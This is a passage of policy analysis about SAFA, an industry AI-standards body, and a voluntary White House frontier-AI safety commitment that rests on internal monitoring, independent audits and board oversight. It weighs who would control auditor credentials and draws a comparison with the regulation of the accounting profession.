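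In June, however, OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* had stated that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules. SAFA is compatible with that position if it ends when Congress acts, but temporary standards tend to last. Thomas presents this as a benefit of joining early, since the first participants would shape norms that are likely to survive once the body gains legal force. It also gives companies outside the founding group a good reason to object now.

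Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, according to Stan. A person who had been involved with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating another organisation. SAFA's founders could answer this criticism by explaining what SAFA would do that the forum does not. A published failure, or a member delaying a release because of one, would be convincing, but another set of voluntary best practices would not.

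### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

On 29 September, five days after The Information described SAFA, Trump met the heads of AI companies at the White House and published a set of voluntary promises, formally named the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which he called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists six signatories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Zuckerberg and Huang, who had opposed new regulation, therefore joined SAFA's three founders in agreeing to independent audits of their companies.

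The commitment has four layers, according to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*:

1. controls on frontier models
2. monitoring within the company
3. independent audits
4. oversight by the company's board

Each safeguard is meant to catch what the others miss. If the controls miss a dangerous ability, a separate team in the company may notice it. An outside auditor may be free of any pressure on that team to keep quiet, and the board is supposed to hear about the problem even if the managers responsible would rather it didn't.

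The last layer depends on the company's board, whose directors have a duty to shareholders who may lose money if a release is late. The document relies on the companies' honour to keep their word. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) concludes that the United States will stick to self-regulation. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) regards it as in many ways a positive step towards a self-regulatory standard, but notes that other questions about governing frontier AI remain open.

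The promise of independent audits could create a lot of work for SAFA. Someone has to decide what auditors should check, how much access they should ask for, what counts as a failure, who is qualified and what "independent" means. If each company decides for itself, one may hire specialists for three months while another pays a consultancy to read its policies for a week, and both can announce that they passed an independent audit. SAFA's planned work on auditors' credentials would make it harder for both to make that claim.

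Appia is a possible alternative to SAFA that OpenAI also supports. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* explains that the project will turn international standards into criteria that outside assessors can check. An auditor could use these criteria without SAFA's approval. Meta would have a particular reason to prefer this route, because its competitors would otherwise control the list of people allowed to inspect its models.

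The history of accounting shows the risk of leaving that list to an industry. American accountants largely regulated themselves until 2002. After frauds at Enron and other companies exposed serious failures by some auditors, Congress created a separate board under the SEC to inspect the firms that audit public companies. AI auditing lacks the professional exams and century of practice that accounting had, so its first rules will depend even more on who writes them.

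The White House was considering whether to give the commitment legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. That decision would change SAFA's position more than anything in its charter. As long as audits are voluntary, a developer that distrusts SAFA's auditors can hire someone else or go without an audit. If the law required an audit and officials accepted only auditors on SAFA's list, three companies' private organisation would decide who could certify all other developers.
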